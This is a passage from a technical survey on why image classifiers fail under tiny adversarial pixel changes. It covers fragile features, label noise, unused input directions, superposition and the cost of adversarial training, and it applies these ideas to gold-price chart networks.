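Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature there is a fragile one that agrees with it on all real pictures and differs only on inputs between them, so by that definition every data set has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues replied that useful fragile features exist, so repairing a network's individual defects won't make adversarial examples go away, but that they had never meant to explain all adversarial examples this way. The two positions are compatible, and it is still unclear which kind of weakness matters at a given budget.

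For each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network, Crawford and colleagues gave the clean and perturbed pictures to four other networks of the same design, trained from different random starts. They measured how far the four networks' average output moved and divided that by the typical distance between real pictures of the two classes to get a score. A score near 1 means the other networks respond as if the picture had really changed class. A score near 0 means they hardly respond, a case Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

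| Budget in intensity levels | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Nearly every attack that changed pixels by up to eight levels also affected the other networks, but most one-level attacks barely affected them. Crawford and colleagues did not test changes smaller than one level, but if the trend continues, failures at a quarter of a level are mostly specific to one network.

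The low scores might instead reflect the small size of the change, in which case they are weak evidence about its content. At one intensity level, the attack succeeds on only about a third of the pictures, presumably those that the network was already close to getting wrong. A slight change along a real feature could be enough to alter the answer on such a picture, but it would hardly affect four networks that were more certain of it.

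Another experiment supports the view that the two weaknesses are separate, because its training method removed quirks but left the fragile features unchanged. Crawford and colleagues trained a network with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss. For attacks of one intensity level, the share scoring below 0.01 fell from 23.1% to 0.5%, and accuracy under attack rose to 79.1%. But the average change needed to shift the features that the networks share stayed at 0.013, or about 3.3 levels.

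Ma trained eight copies of each gold-chart network, so a similar test would take little extra work. If a quarter-level perturbation computed on one copy of ResNet-18 also reversed the predictions of the other seven, the copies would all be relying on the same fragile feature of the charts. Otherwise, each copy would have its own defects.

### Gradient descent passes over sturdier networks

In the accuracy theorem, the weakness comes from the data. Several other proofs show that training can produce a fragile network even when an accurate and robust one exists. They all concern networks with two layers of weights and ReLU units, which output zero until their input passes a threshold.

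Suppose that pictures have 10,000 input values and fall into 100 clusters, half labelled +1 and half −1. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another, each at a distance of 100 from the origin. A robust network gives each cluster its own unit, which responds to that cluster alone. With a suitable threshold, a picture at a cluster's centre has to move a distance of 50 before its unit switches off.

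A simpler classifier adds up the centres of the +1 clusters, subtracts those of the −1 clusters and scales the result so that the output at each centre is +1 or −1. It also classifies every cluster correctly. For any given picture, 99 of the 100 centres contribute nothing to the output, but an attacker can still change the output by moving the picture along their directions. A step of length 10, split evenly among the 100 directions, moves the picture by 1 in each. Each move changes the output by 0.01, and together they bring it to zero. In general, the averaging classifier fails at a distance of about √(d/k), where d is the number of input values and k the number of clusters, while the sturdy classifier withstands changes up to a distance proportional to √d.

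Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training leads to fragility of this kind. They used a known result about gradient descent with very small steps. Once it classifies all the training examples correctly, it goes on to approach a solution of

$$\min_\theta \; \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad y_i\, N_\theta(x_i) \ge 1 \;\text{ for every training example } i ,$$

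where N is the network's output. In words, it looks for small weights that still give each example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. (The solution may not have the smallest weights possible, but it meets the conditions that a minimum would have to meet.)

In the example with 100 clusters, both networks fit the training data perfectly, but the pressure towards small weights favours the one that shares units between clusters over the sturdier one with a separate unit for each cluster. Two units that average the centres can satisfy the constraint with squared weights that sum to about 0.28, while one unit per cluster needs a sum of at least 2.

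The proofs rest on different assumptions:

- Vardi and colleagues assume training examples that are nearly at right angles to one another, which limits their number to roughly the number of input values or fewer. The result covers only the training examples themselves.
- Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend it to new examples and much larger training sets. They assume bell-shaped clusters whose centres are nearly at right angles, with a fair share of clusters in each class. The result holds for any number of units, so making the network wider doesn't help.
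- Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, follow training for a finite number of steps, where the earlier proofs describe only its limit. They show that each unit's weights approach an average of its class's cluster centres. In return they assume exact right angles, train only the first layer, and require d to be at least of the order of k¹⁰. Ignoring constants, a chart with 65,536 pixels could then have only three clusters.

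Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels remove the problem in their model. If each training example is labelled with its cluster, the network learns one centre per output and becomes about as robust as the data allow, even if its outputs are later merged into two classes. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels was more robust on the two-group task than one trained on the two group labels. Sanyal and colleagues had earlier found the same with the fine and coarse labels of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The gold-chart networks were trained only on the labels "rise" and "fall", each of which covers many different market patterns, so coarse labels may have made them less robust too.

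All three proofs measure perturbations by Euclidean length, which can be converted to a change per pixel. Spread evenly over all d pixels, a length of √(d/k) is 1/√k per pixel, where a typical pixel value is about 1. Frei and colleagues allow k to be at most about a tenth of d, so for a 65,536-pixel chart the smallest change their proof covers is roughly 0.012, or three intensity levels if 1 stands for white. This estimate ignores constants, but a quarter of a level is still much smaller than the changes the proofs can explain. The proofs show that training can be biased toward fragile networks, but only for networks far simpler than ResNet-18.

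### Fitting wrong labels

Another possible cause is label noise, or wrong labels in the training data. Large networks can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do well on new pictures, which researchers call benign overfitting. Sanyal and colleagues argue that it harms robustness, because once a network has fitted a wrong label, a small change to a nearby picture can make the network give that picture the same wrong label.

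Their theorem makes this precise. Suppose the pictures fall into 100 equally likely groups, each within one class and small enough that a perturbation within the budget can turn any picture into any other in its group. If 10% of the training labels are flipped at random, about 9,200 training pictures give a 99% chance that every group contains at least one flipped label. Any classifier that fits all the training labels then gives a wrong answer somewhere within the perturbation budget of every picture, so its robust accuracy is zero, although its clean accuracy may be close to 100%.

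Experiments show the same effect. On handwritten digits, Sanyal and colleagues found that adding wrong labels raised the error under attack sharply, while the error on clean digits rose much more slowly. In another test, they gave random labels to 15% of the digits. A naturally trained network fitted all the training labels, while an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were randomised.

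In an example from Nakkiran, the task is to tell all-white pictures from all-black ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier withstands changes of about 115 intensity levels. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels misclassified almost every test picture after a change of about 1.3 levels. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust. The fragility required both kinds of noise, because without pixel noise a mislabelled white picture would be identical to the correctly labelled ones and the network could not fit its label. The task has no useful fragile feature to learn, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

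*The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reaches a similar theoretical conclusion, that overfitting noise can make the risk under attack grow extremely large even when the true function is robust.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed most of the assumptions about the data. They proved that, with enough training examples, any classifier that fits randomly flipped labels is open to attack on at least a quarter of all pictures. For handwritten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.2, the theorem needs something like 10⁷⁸⁴ examples, but the effect already appears with 50,000. They also proved that no general theorem can do much better, because some classifiers fit each wrong label within a tiny region and stay robust everywhere else. Networks evidently don't do this, since fitting one wrong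 label seems to change their answers over a much wider region.

The kind of labelling error matters too. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, and the networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels. Random errors at the same rate reduced robustness much more. People tend to mislabel unusual pictures, and a wrong label on such a picture makes few others vulnerable because few are close to it.

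### Are price labels noisy enough to matter?

Next-day price labels are extremely noisy in this sense. If the best possible forecast from a chart is right 55% of the time, then 45% of the labels contradict it, which would be about 620 of Ma's 1,380 training cases. There is no obvious reason for these labels to fall mainly on unusual-looking charts, so they probably resemble random flips more than human mistakes.

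Consecutive charts, which share 14 of their 15 days, can also easily have opposite labels. Convolutional networks respond similarly to a pattern and to the same pattern shifted sideways, so a network that fits both labels must react strongly to small differences.

Both late-fusion networks were far more confident than accurate, which suggests that they fit noise. But the small network was more confident than ResNet-18 and also much more robust, so overfitting alone doesn't explain why only ResNet-18 collapsed. Label noise on this scale also can't be necessary for failure below one intensity level, since ordinary ImageNet networks fail there with far cleaner labels.

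Label noise is a plausible cause of the weakness in chart models, but Ma did not test it. One could test it by keeping the same charts and the same ResNet-18 but replacing the labels with something the chart fully determines, such as whether the last closing price is above the 15-day average. If the network still failed at a quarter of a level, noisy labels would not be the main cause. If it became robust, noisy labels would probably be the main cause, but the new task would also be easier, which may itself widen the margin.

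## Do models respond to directions their data never use?

An attack can change each pixel of a picture independently, but real pictures vary in far fewer ways. Most of the changes an attacker can make therefore never occur in training, and a network's response to them may be largely accidental.

The indicator pictures in the gold-chart study are an extreme case. Each begins as 225 numbers, which the software stretches over 65,536 pixels. Depending on how it does this, each pixel is either a copy of one number or a fixed weighted average of several, apart from rounding. The pictures therefore vary in at most 225 independent directions, where a direction is a pattern of changes across all the pixels. At least 65,311 directions, or 99.7%, are unused.

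Photographs are less extreme. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) reports that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variation between pictures. For MNIST digits, 153 of 784 directions do.

These counts come from treating the data as flat. A curled sheet of paper extends in three dimensions, but an ant on it can move in only two. Researchers call that smaller number the intrinsic dimension. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) estimated intrinsic dimension with three methods in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*.

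| Pictures | Numbers per picture | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 13 to 38 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 to 32 |
| ImageNet dogs and churches, 64 × 64 pixels | 12,288 | 12 to 29 |
| The same photographs, 320 × 320 pixels | 307,200 | 12 to 31 |

Raising the resolution of the dogs and churches added nearly 295,000 numbers per picture and almost no intrinsic dimensions.

### Weights that training never moves

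A linear model shows what happens in an unused direction. Its output is the weighted sum w·x, and one step of gradient descent on a picture x with label y changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\, L'(w\cdot x,\, y)\; x ,$$

where α is the step size and L′ is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. Every step adds or subtracts a multiple of a training picture. If a direction u is at right angles to all the training pictures, so that u·x = 0, then u·w keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

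Suppose a linear model is trained on two-pixel images in which both pixels are always equal. Its weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, and training adds 1 to each, giving 1.3 and 0.9. The weights still differ by 0.4, so an attack that brightens the left pixel and darkens the right by the same amount shifts the output by 0.4 times that amount, even though the two pixels never differed in training.

If the starting weights are random with a standard deviation of 1/256, a common choice for this many inputs, the absolute values of these leftovers sum to about 204 over 65,536 pixels. A quarter-level attack can then shift the output by about 0.2 through the leftovers alone. That is enough to reverse an answer given with 54% confidence, but reversing one given with 80% confidence would take about 1.7 levels. Starting all the weights at zero would remove the leftovers from a linear model, but a deep network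 can't learn from an all-zero start.

Melamed and colleagues proved that a similar effect occurs in networks with two layers and ReLU units, when only the first layer learns and the data lie in a flat subspace. Let d be the number of inputs, ℓ the number of unused directions, m the number of units, and k the number of units active on a given picture. With high probability, the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions has a Euclidean length of at least

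$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{d}} .$$

For an indicator picture with half the units active, this is about 0.5. If the gradient stayed constant, a change of length 2, or about two intensity levels per pixel when spread evenly, would shift the output by 1.

They also proved that a small perturbation reverses the model's answer, which a large gradient alone doesn't guarantee. The same direction works for every picture in the subspace, and only the required size varies. They build this direction by summing the unused parts of the weights of all units that push towards the wrong answer, then subtracting those of all units that push towards the right one. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so each unit responds mainly to its own part of this sum.

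The guarantee is loose at this scale. If a quarter of the units are active and push towards the wrong answer, it allows a change of up to about 45 levels per pixel for each unit of output. For pictures of 65,536 pixels, it also covers only networks with up to about 100 hidden units. The proof therefore supports the mechanism, but its bound is far too loose to predict failure at a quarter of a level.

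Melamed and colleagues found more direct evidence in deeper networks. They reduced MNIST digits to 32 directions and trained three-layer networks on them, dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. Smaller starting weights made the networks harder to attack through the unused directions but hardly affected attacks confined to the 32 used ones. Since only the starting weights changed, the starting weights left in the unused directions must have caused part of the weakness.

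### Do the leftovers matter after long training?

Haldar and colleagues object that the leftovers should become negligible if training runs long enough. Once a network fits all its training pictures, larger outputs still lower the usual loss, so the weights keep growing in the directions that the pictures use. The leftovers stay the same size, so their share of the network's response shrinks.

They propose another source of weakness that would remain. If the pictures form clusters, and each cluster has a slight random offset in the extra directions, the network learns to respond to these offsets, although they add little information to the main directions. In their model, the change per pixel needed to cause an error shrinks towards zero as the number of extra directions grows. This can't apply to exactly enlarged indicator pictures, because the 225 values determine every pixel, so there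 can be no such offsets. For those pictures, the leftovers are the relevant explanation, and their effect depends on how long training ran.

Haldar and colleagues tested the role of extra dimensions by adding plain grey borders to MNIST digits. The borders carry no information, but networks trained on the larger pictures were easier to attack. The Euclidean length of a successful attack also fell before levelling off, which shows that the networks themselves had become more sensitive. Attacks under an ℓ∞ budget can't show this on their own, because that budget lets the attacker change more pixels in a larger picture, whereas a limit on Euclidean length gives no extra allowance for extra pixels.

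ResNet-18 networks trained to tell dogs from churches also became more fragile at higher resolution, while their accuracy on clean pictures stayed at about 99%. That comparison used only an ℓ∞ limit on the pixel changes, so it can't show how much of the added fragility came from greater sensitivity and how much from the larger number of pixels under attack.

Removing unused directions usually doesn't make a network robust, so they are probably only part of the problem. In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, the same three researchers and a fourth (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cite earlier studies in which compressing the data to its main directions did not improve robustness. They suggest that directions in which pictures vary only slightly also make networks vulnerable, because networks learn them slowly.

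Their example is telling birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most cases, but a few large insects have wings as long as a hummingbird's. The presence of a beak separates those cases too, but it varies much less, so gradient descent takes longer to learn how much weight to give it. In their linear models, the number of steps grows with the square of the ratio between the two features' spreads, so a feature that varies a tenth as much takes about 100 times as many steps. Meanwhile, the network may classify every training example correctly with a boundary that runs very close to some of them.

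They then trained ordinary networks for up to 4,000 passes through the data. Robust accuracy kept rising long after clean accuracy levelled off, and reached about 60% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to eight intensity levels. That figure is probably far too high, because they attacked with PGD, which can stall when long training has made a network very confident. An attack that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's outputs would show how much of the improvement is real.

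### A possible reason for ResNet-18's collapse

Unused directions might help explain why the pretrained ResNet-18 fell so much further than the small gold-chart network. Nobody has tested this.

Both networks use small convolution filters. Inside a flat block of equal pixels, a filter's response depends only on the sum of its weights, so training can adjust the differences between those weights only where blocks meet. The small network starts with random filters, while ResNet-18 starts with layers that ImageNet training has tuned to edges, fur and other fine texture. Training on indicator pictures puts little pressure on those layers to change. A faint texture that an attack adds inside the flat blocks could therefore trigger strong responses that played no part in predicting gold.

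This would fit with ResNet-18 failing more completely on indicators than on price charts, which contain sharp lines. But Ma also had to adapt the first convolution, because the gold images have one or two channels while photographs have three. If that layer restarted from random weights, only the later layers started from pretrained ones. ResNet-18's greater depth could also explain the difference on its own.

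One useful experiment would be to train the same ResNet-18 from random weights and attack it again. Another, suggested earlier, would be to attack the original matrix before enlarging it, which confines the attack to the 225 directions the data use. If the pretrained network kept most of its accuracy under that attack, its failure would be due mainly to the unused directions.

### How many images does a network call a cat?

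In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a given class with probability above 0.9, including images that don't look like anything recognizable. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class.

To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the probability of, say, "cat". They clip each pixel to the range from black to white and stop when the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this from fresh noise gives a collection of images that the network classifies as cats with high confidence.

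They measure the dimension of this collection in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ along the collection's principal directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

Three equal variances give 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give only 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction. The other measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically twice as far as the first in one dimension, but only 3.5% farther in 20 dimensions. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the sample is enormous.

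| Set of images | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Images that a naturally trained CIFAR-10 network assigns to one class | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |

The network's accuracy was 94.8% on clean images and 0% under adversarial changes of up to eight intensity levels. On ImageNet, the ratio for an ordinary ResNet-50 was over 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set this large passes close to every image, so a small change can always turn a dog photograph into something the network calls a cat.

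A simple model supports the geometry, but it predicts much larger distances than real networks show. The squared difference between two independent random pixel values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, so two random images with D values are at an average squared distance of D/6. If one image can move freely within a flat set of dimension d, it can remove the difference in d directions, which leaves (D − d)/6. In their simulations with sets of limited size, the squared distance falls from about 500 for low dimensions to about 50 for the full 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is still about 33 intensity levels per value, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 networks fail at little more than one.

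In the strict mathematical sense, every set of images that a network gives a probability above 0.9 has the full dimension, because any sufficiently small change to an image at 0.95 leaves it above 0.9. The same is true of people, who still see a cat after slight changes to any of the pixels. The measured dimensions are participation ratios, which measure how widely the samples spread and so depend on where the search began. White noise spreads equally in all directions, so if a search that starts from it reaches 0.9 after only small changes, the samples will still be nearly white noise and the ratio will be close to its maximum.

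This seems to be what happened with the ordinary network. Its samples look like noise, and their variances cluster around 0.1, close to the starting noise's variance of 1/12. CLIP, which matches images to text, produced a similar ratio for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. It is still striking that almost any noise image lies close to one that the network confidently classifies as a cat. But the figure of 3,060 is largely another way of expressing that finding, and the figure for photographs comes from a collection that never started as noise.

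### Eighteen networks and the question of cause

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, whose robust accuracy under pixel changes of up to eight intensity levels ranged from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower measured dimensions, and their sets lay farther from random images. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, and some samples from their lowest-dimensional classes looked like horses, dogs or deer. Dimension and distance followed the same trend with robust accuracy on ImageNet.

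The trend fits their theory, but it doesn't show that a lower dimension makes a network robust. None of the networks had been trained to reduce the dimension directly, and training against attacks could produce both the lower dimension and the robustness. The sampling method may also create part of the correlation. A robust network's outputs are hard to change, so the search must move farther from the noise, and the samples lose more of the noise's spread.

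Partial robustness may not require a very low dimension. One of the 18 networks kept 43.2% accuracy under changes of eight levels, even though its participation ratios ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs and its samples still looked like noise. Resisting changes of a quarter of a level should be much easier, so it may require hardly any reduction in dimension. A direct test would be to penalise the spread of these samples during otherwise ordinary training and measure whether robust accuracy rises under several strong attacks.

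### Are nearby errors unavoidable?

Theorists who call adversarial examples inevitable disagree about which dimension causes them. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Gilmer and colleagues trace the problem in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) to the dimension of the data, while Shafahi and colleagues trace it in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) to the dimension of the space of all images.

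A sphere shows the kind of geometry involved. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of a sphere's surface. The arrangement that keeps those errors farthest from everything else is a single round cap. On an ordinary globe, a cap of that size at the north pole begins about 78 degrees from the equator, so most of the surface is far from any error. In n dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. One coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations out, at

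$$\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

With n = 65,536, the nearest error is therefore at most 0.9% of the radius away for half of all points. For medium-grey pictures, this distance is about 1.2 intensity levels per pixel if the change is spread evenly. Any other arrangement of the errors would bring them at least as close to most points.

The argument is weakest in assuming that pictures fill the sphere. Indicator pictures vary in only 225 directions, and on a sphere of that dimension the same argument gives a distance of about 16% of the radius, 17 times as far. Errors may well exist closer, outside the data's directions, but the argument can't prove it, because no pictures there count towards the 1%. Measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, which made one such bound meaningless for real image classes, are consistent with this weakness.

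Adversarial examples aren't inevitable at budgets below half a level, because a classifier of stored pictures can remove the change by rounding each pixel to the nearest level, without losing clean accuracy. At larger budgets, the 18 networks have robust accuracies ranging from zero to over 70%, even though they all receive the same number of pixels and are tested on the same photographs. Dimension may therefore make robustness hard to achieve, but it doesn't determine how robust a given network will be.

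### More features than dimensions

Crowding can also occur inside a network. Each layer converts a picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a network can represent a feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of those lists. A 512-dimensional space can have at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a network can store more features than that if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

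Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. For example, three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but activating one at strength 1 then produces a reading of −0.5 for each of the others. These errors stay manageable on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many features in combinations that never occur naturally.

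Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) first tested this on an artificial task in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Each input lists pieces of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network must compress the evidence into m numbers, with m smaller than k, before it answers. Because the rule is exact, the researchers could check that an attack had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

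If W is the matrix that compresses the input, and w₁ and w₂ are the directions along which the network reads classes 1 and 2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 under a Euclidean budget is proportional to

$$W^{\top}(w_2 - w_1) .$$

Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and the network compresses evidence for each class along the direction it reads for that class. If a third class has the direction (1, 1)/√2, the attack doesn't change its evidence. If the direction is (1, −1)/√2, the attack lowers its evidence 1.4 times as much as the evidence for class 1. The change looks arbitrary in the input, but it follows from the overlaps between the class directions.

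PGD found almost the same perturbations without using this formula. Their cosine similarity to the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means the same direction), compared with zero for random directions. With a bottleneck of five numbers, robust accuracy fell from 87.2% for ten classes to 33.5% for 20. When the bottleneck had one dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, so superposition clearly causes the weakness in this setting.

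The overlaps also affected whether an attack on one network worked on another. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 98% when correlations in the data made every network arrange its features in almost the same way.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a similar bottleneck before the last layer of vision transformers, which process a picture as a grid of patches. They used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target. For attacks of two intensity levels on CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.89 when the bottleneck held two numbers and 0.16 when it held ten.

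The accuracies under attack are much less favourable to superposition as the main cause.

| Numbers in the bottleneck | Average overlap between classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack at two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Widening the bottleneck removed most of the overlap but didn't make the networks much harder to attack. The attack turned about 80% of the right answers wrong with the narrowest bottleneck and about 85% with the widest, so overlap in the last layer isn't what makes these networks fragile. Stevinson and colleagues note that a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation either, since widening did improve accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures. Overlap predicts which other classes an attack will disturb, but it doesn't explain why such small pixel changes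 move the bottleneck activations so far.

In the theory of Melamed and colleagues, weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights, helps because it reduces the leftover weight components in unused directions. But Stevinson and colleagues found that stronger weight decay compressed a transformer's features from 29 effective dimensions to six and made the overlaps better predictors of an attack's side effects. They warn that this could create new weaknesses, though the correlation alone doesn't show that robust accuracy fell.

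Superposition of classes can't explain the gold-chart failures, because separating "rise" from "fall" takes only one direction and ResNet-18's last layer has 512 dimensions. Features in earlier layers could still overlap. Finding those features requires tools that extract unlabelled features from a network, and Stevinson and colleagues have only preliminary results from such tools, on a version of CLIP.

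## What makes a model robust at these budgets, and what does it cost?

Bigger networks and training sets help a little, but in tests so far neither has let a naturally trained network keep most of its accuracy on full-sized photographs at a budget of one intensity level. Adversarial training can do this. On photographs, it reduces clean accuracy only slightly at budgets well below one level, and usually much more at two to four levels.

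### Size, data and architecture

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 naturally trained ImageNet networks, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). For each photograph they picked a wrong class at random and measured how far an iterative version of FGSM had to move the pixels to reach it. The more accurate networks tended to need smaller changes. On the 0-to-1 scale, the line they fitted was

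$$\text{distance} \approx 0.062 + 0.029 \,\ln(1 - \text{accuracy}) .$$

This gives about 9.6 intensity levels for AlexNet, which was right 56.9% of the time, and 2.8 for NASNet, which was right 82.7% of the time.

The line doesn't show that more accurate networks have to be less robust. Su and colleagues fitted it only to the six networks on the frontier, those that no other network beat on both accuracy and robustness. Of any two such networks, the more accurate is always less robust, because otherwise it would beat the other on both. Away from the frontier, a small MobileNet was only 59.1% accurate and was still one of the most fragile networks in the study. The line also reaches zero robustness at about 88% accuracy, which later networks have passed.

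Su and colleagues found that a network's robustness depended more on its design than on its size. Networks from the same family were about equally robust, though deeper ones were slightly more so.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues tested much larger networks with pixel changes of at most one intensity level. They compared ResNets with vision transformers and varied the number of pretraining images. The table gives accuracy under PGD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Without an attack, the networks' accuracy ranged from 75% to 86%.

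| Network | Parameters | 1.3 million training images | 12.8 million | 300 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101x1 | 45 million | 2.0% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| ResNet-101x3 | 401 million | 7.3% | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-152x4 | 965 million | 10.5% | 13.9% | 17.9% |
| Transformer ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 14.3% | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Transformer ViT-L/16 | 307 million | 13.0% | 16.2% | 19.7% |

More data helped the larger networks and hurt the smaller transformer. With the smallest training set, transformers did better than ResNets of similar size, but this advantage had mostly disappeared at 300 million images. The best result in the study was 24.7%. Even that may be too high, because the attack took eight steps of an eighth of a level and so could only just reach the edge of the budget, as with Ma's attack.

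The attacks also barely transferred between the two designs. Perturbations that cut the smaller transformer's accuracy to 5.4% lowered a ResNet's by only 2.5 percentage points. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 finding that most one-level attacks exploit something specific to one network. Combining the two designs might not be a defence, however, because an attacker who has both networks can attack them together. A second picture gave the gold-chart ResNet-18 similarly little protection.

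### CLIP and the models built on it

CLIP isn't robust, even though it learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions and can sort pictures into classes it wasn't trained to recognise. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found it more vulnerable to attack than standard ImageNet networks. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), the original model "breaks completely" at budgets of two and four levels. In the 2026 study of picture size described earlier, changes far below one level fooled a CLIP-based classifier.

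Models that answer questions about images often use CLIP as their image encoder. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked one of these, LLaVA-1.5, on 500 questions. Its accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 80.4% with a budget of two intensity levels, and to 76.8% with 16. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which uses a different image encoder, fell from 42.8% to 36.2% with a budget of two levels.

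These small drops probably reflect a weak attack and lenient scoring more than robust models. At two levels, the attack took only five steps. An answer counted as right if it contained any of the human answers or was part of one. Llama's accuracy was also higher at 16 levels (36.2%) than at eight (33.0%). A strong attack should never do worse with a larger budget, because every change allowed at eight levels is also allowed at 16. Fox and colleagues cite 2023 work in which Schlarmann and Hein fully controlled the captions of a similar model, OpenFlamingo, with changes of one level.

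In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) tried to protect CLIP without retraining it. They noticed that adding a little random noise to an attacked picture moves CLIP's internal summary of it unusually little. Their defence adds noise to each incoming picture and measures this movement. If the movement is unusually small, the defence runs a short PGD attack of its own to push the summary as far as it can from where it started. This improved accuracy under attack on 16 sets of images, with little loss of accuracy on clean ones. They also note that attackers have beaten earlier defences of this type with attacks designed specifically for them.

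### Adversarial training, step by step

Adversarial training changes what the network learns from. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, set out the standard procedure, which repeats four steps for each batch of training pictures:

1. Start each picture's perturbation at zero or at a random point within the budget.
2. Run PGD against the current network for N steps, keeping every pixel within the budget.
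3. Calculate the loss on the perturbed pictures, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The software can't prepare the perturbed pictures in advance, because each change to the weights also changes which perturbations do the most damage.

Most of the extra cost comes from the second step. Calculating how the loss depends on the pixels takes about as much work as calculating how it depends on the weights. Natural training makes one such calculation per batch, while adversarial training makes N + 1. With seven PGD steps, training should therefore take about eight times as long. On CIFAR-10 it took 5,418 minutes against 780, or about seven times as long, according to Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*

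Computing time would hardly matter for the gold charts, because Ma's main experiment had only 1,380 training cases. ImageNet has more than 900 times as many.

### What "free" means

Shafahi and colleagues call their adversarial training "free" because it takes almost no longer than natural training. The calculation that gives the gradient for the weights can also give the gradient for the pixels, so the method updates the perturbation and the weights together. This allows only one attack step each time it trains on a batch, so it trains on each batch several times in a row and makes correspondingly fewer passes through the data set.

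| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD at eight levels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 minutes |
| Adversarial, seven PGD steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 minutes |
| "Free", each batch used eight times | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 minutes |

In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong and colleagues set out to train robust models faster than the "free" method does. They went back to single-step FGSM but started it from a random point within the budget. Each pass through the data takes twice as much computation as in natural training, but they needed far fewer passes. On ImageNet, training took 12 hours, compared with 52 for the free method on the same machine, with about the same accuracy under attack.

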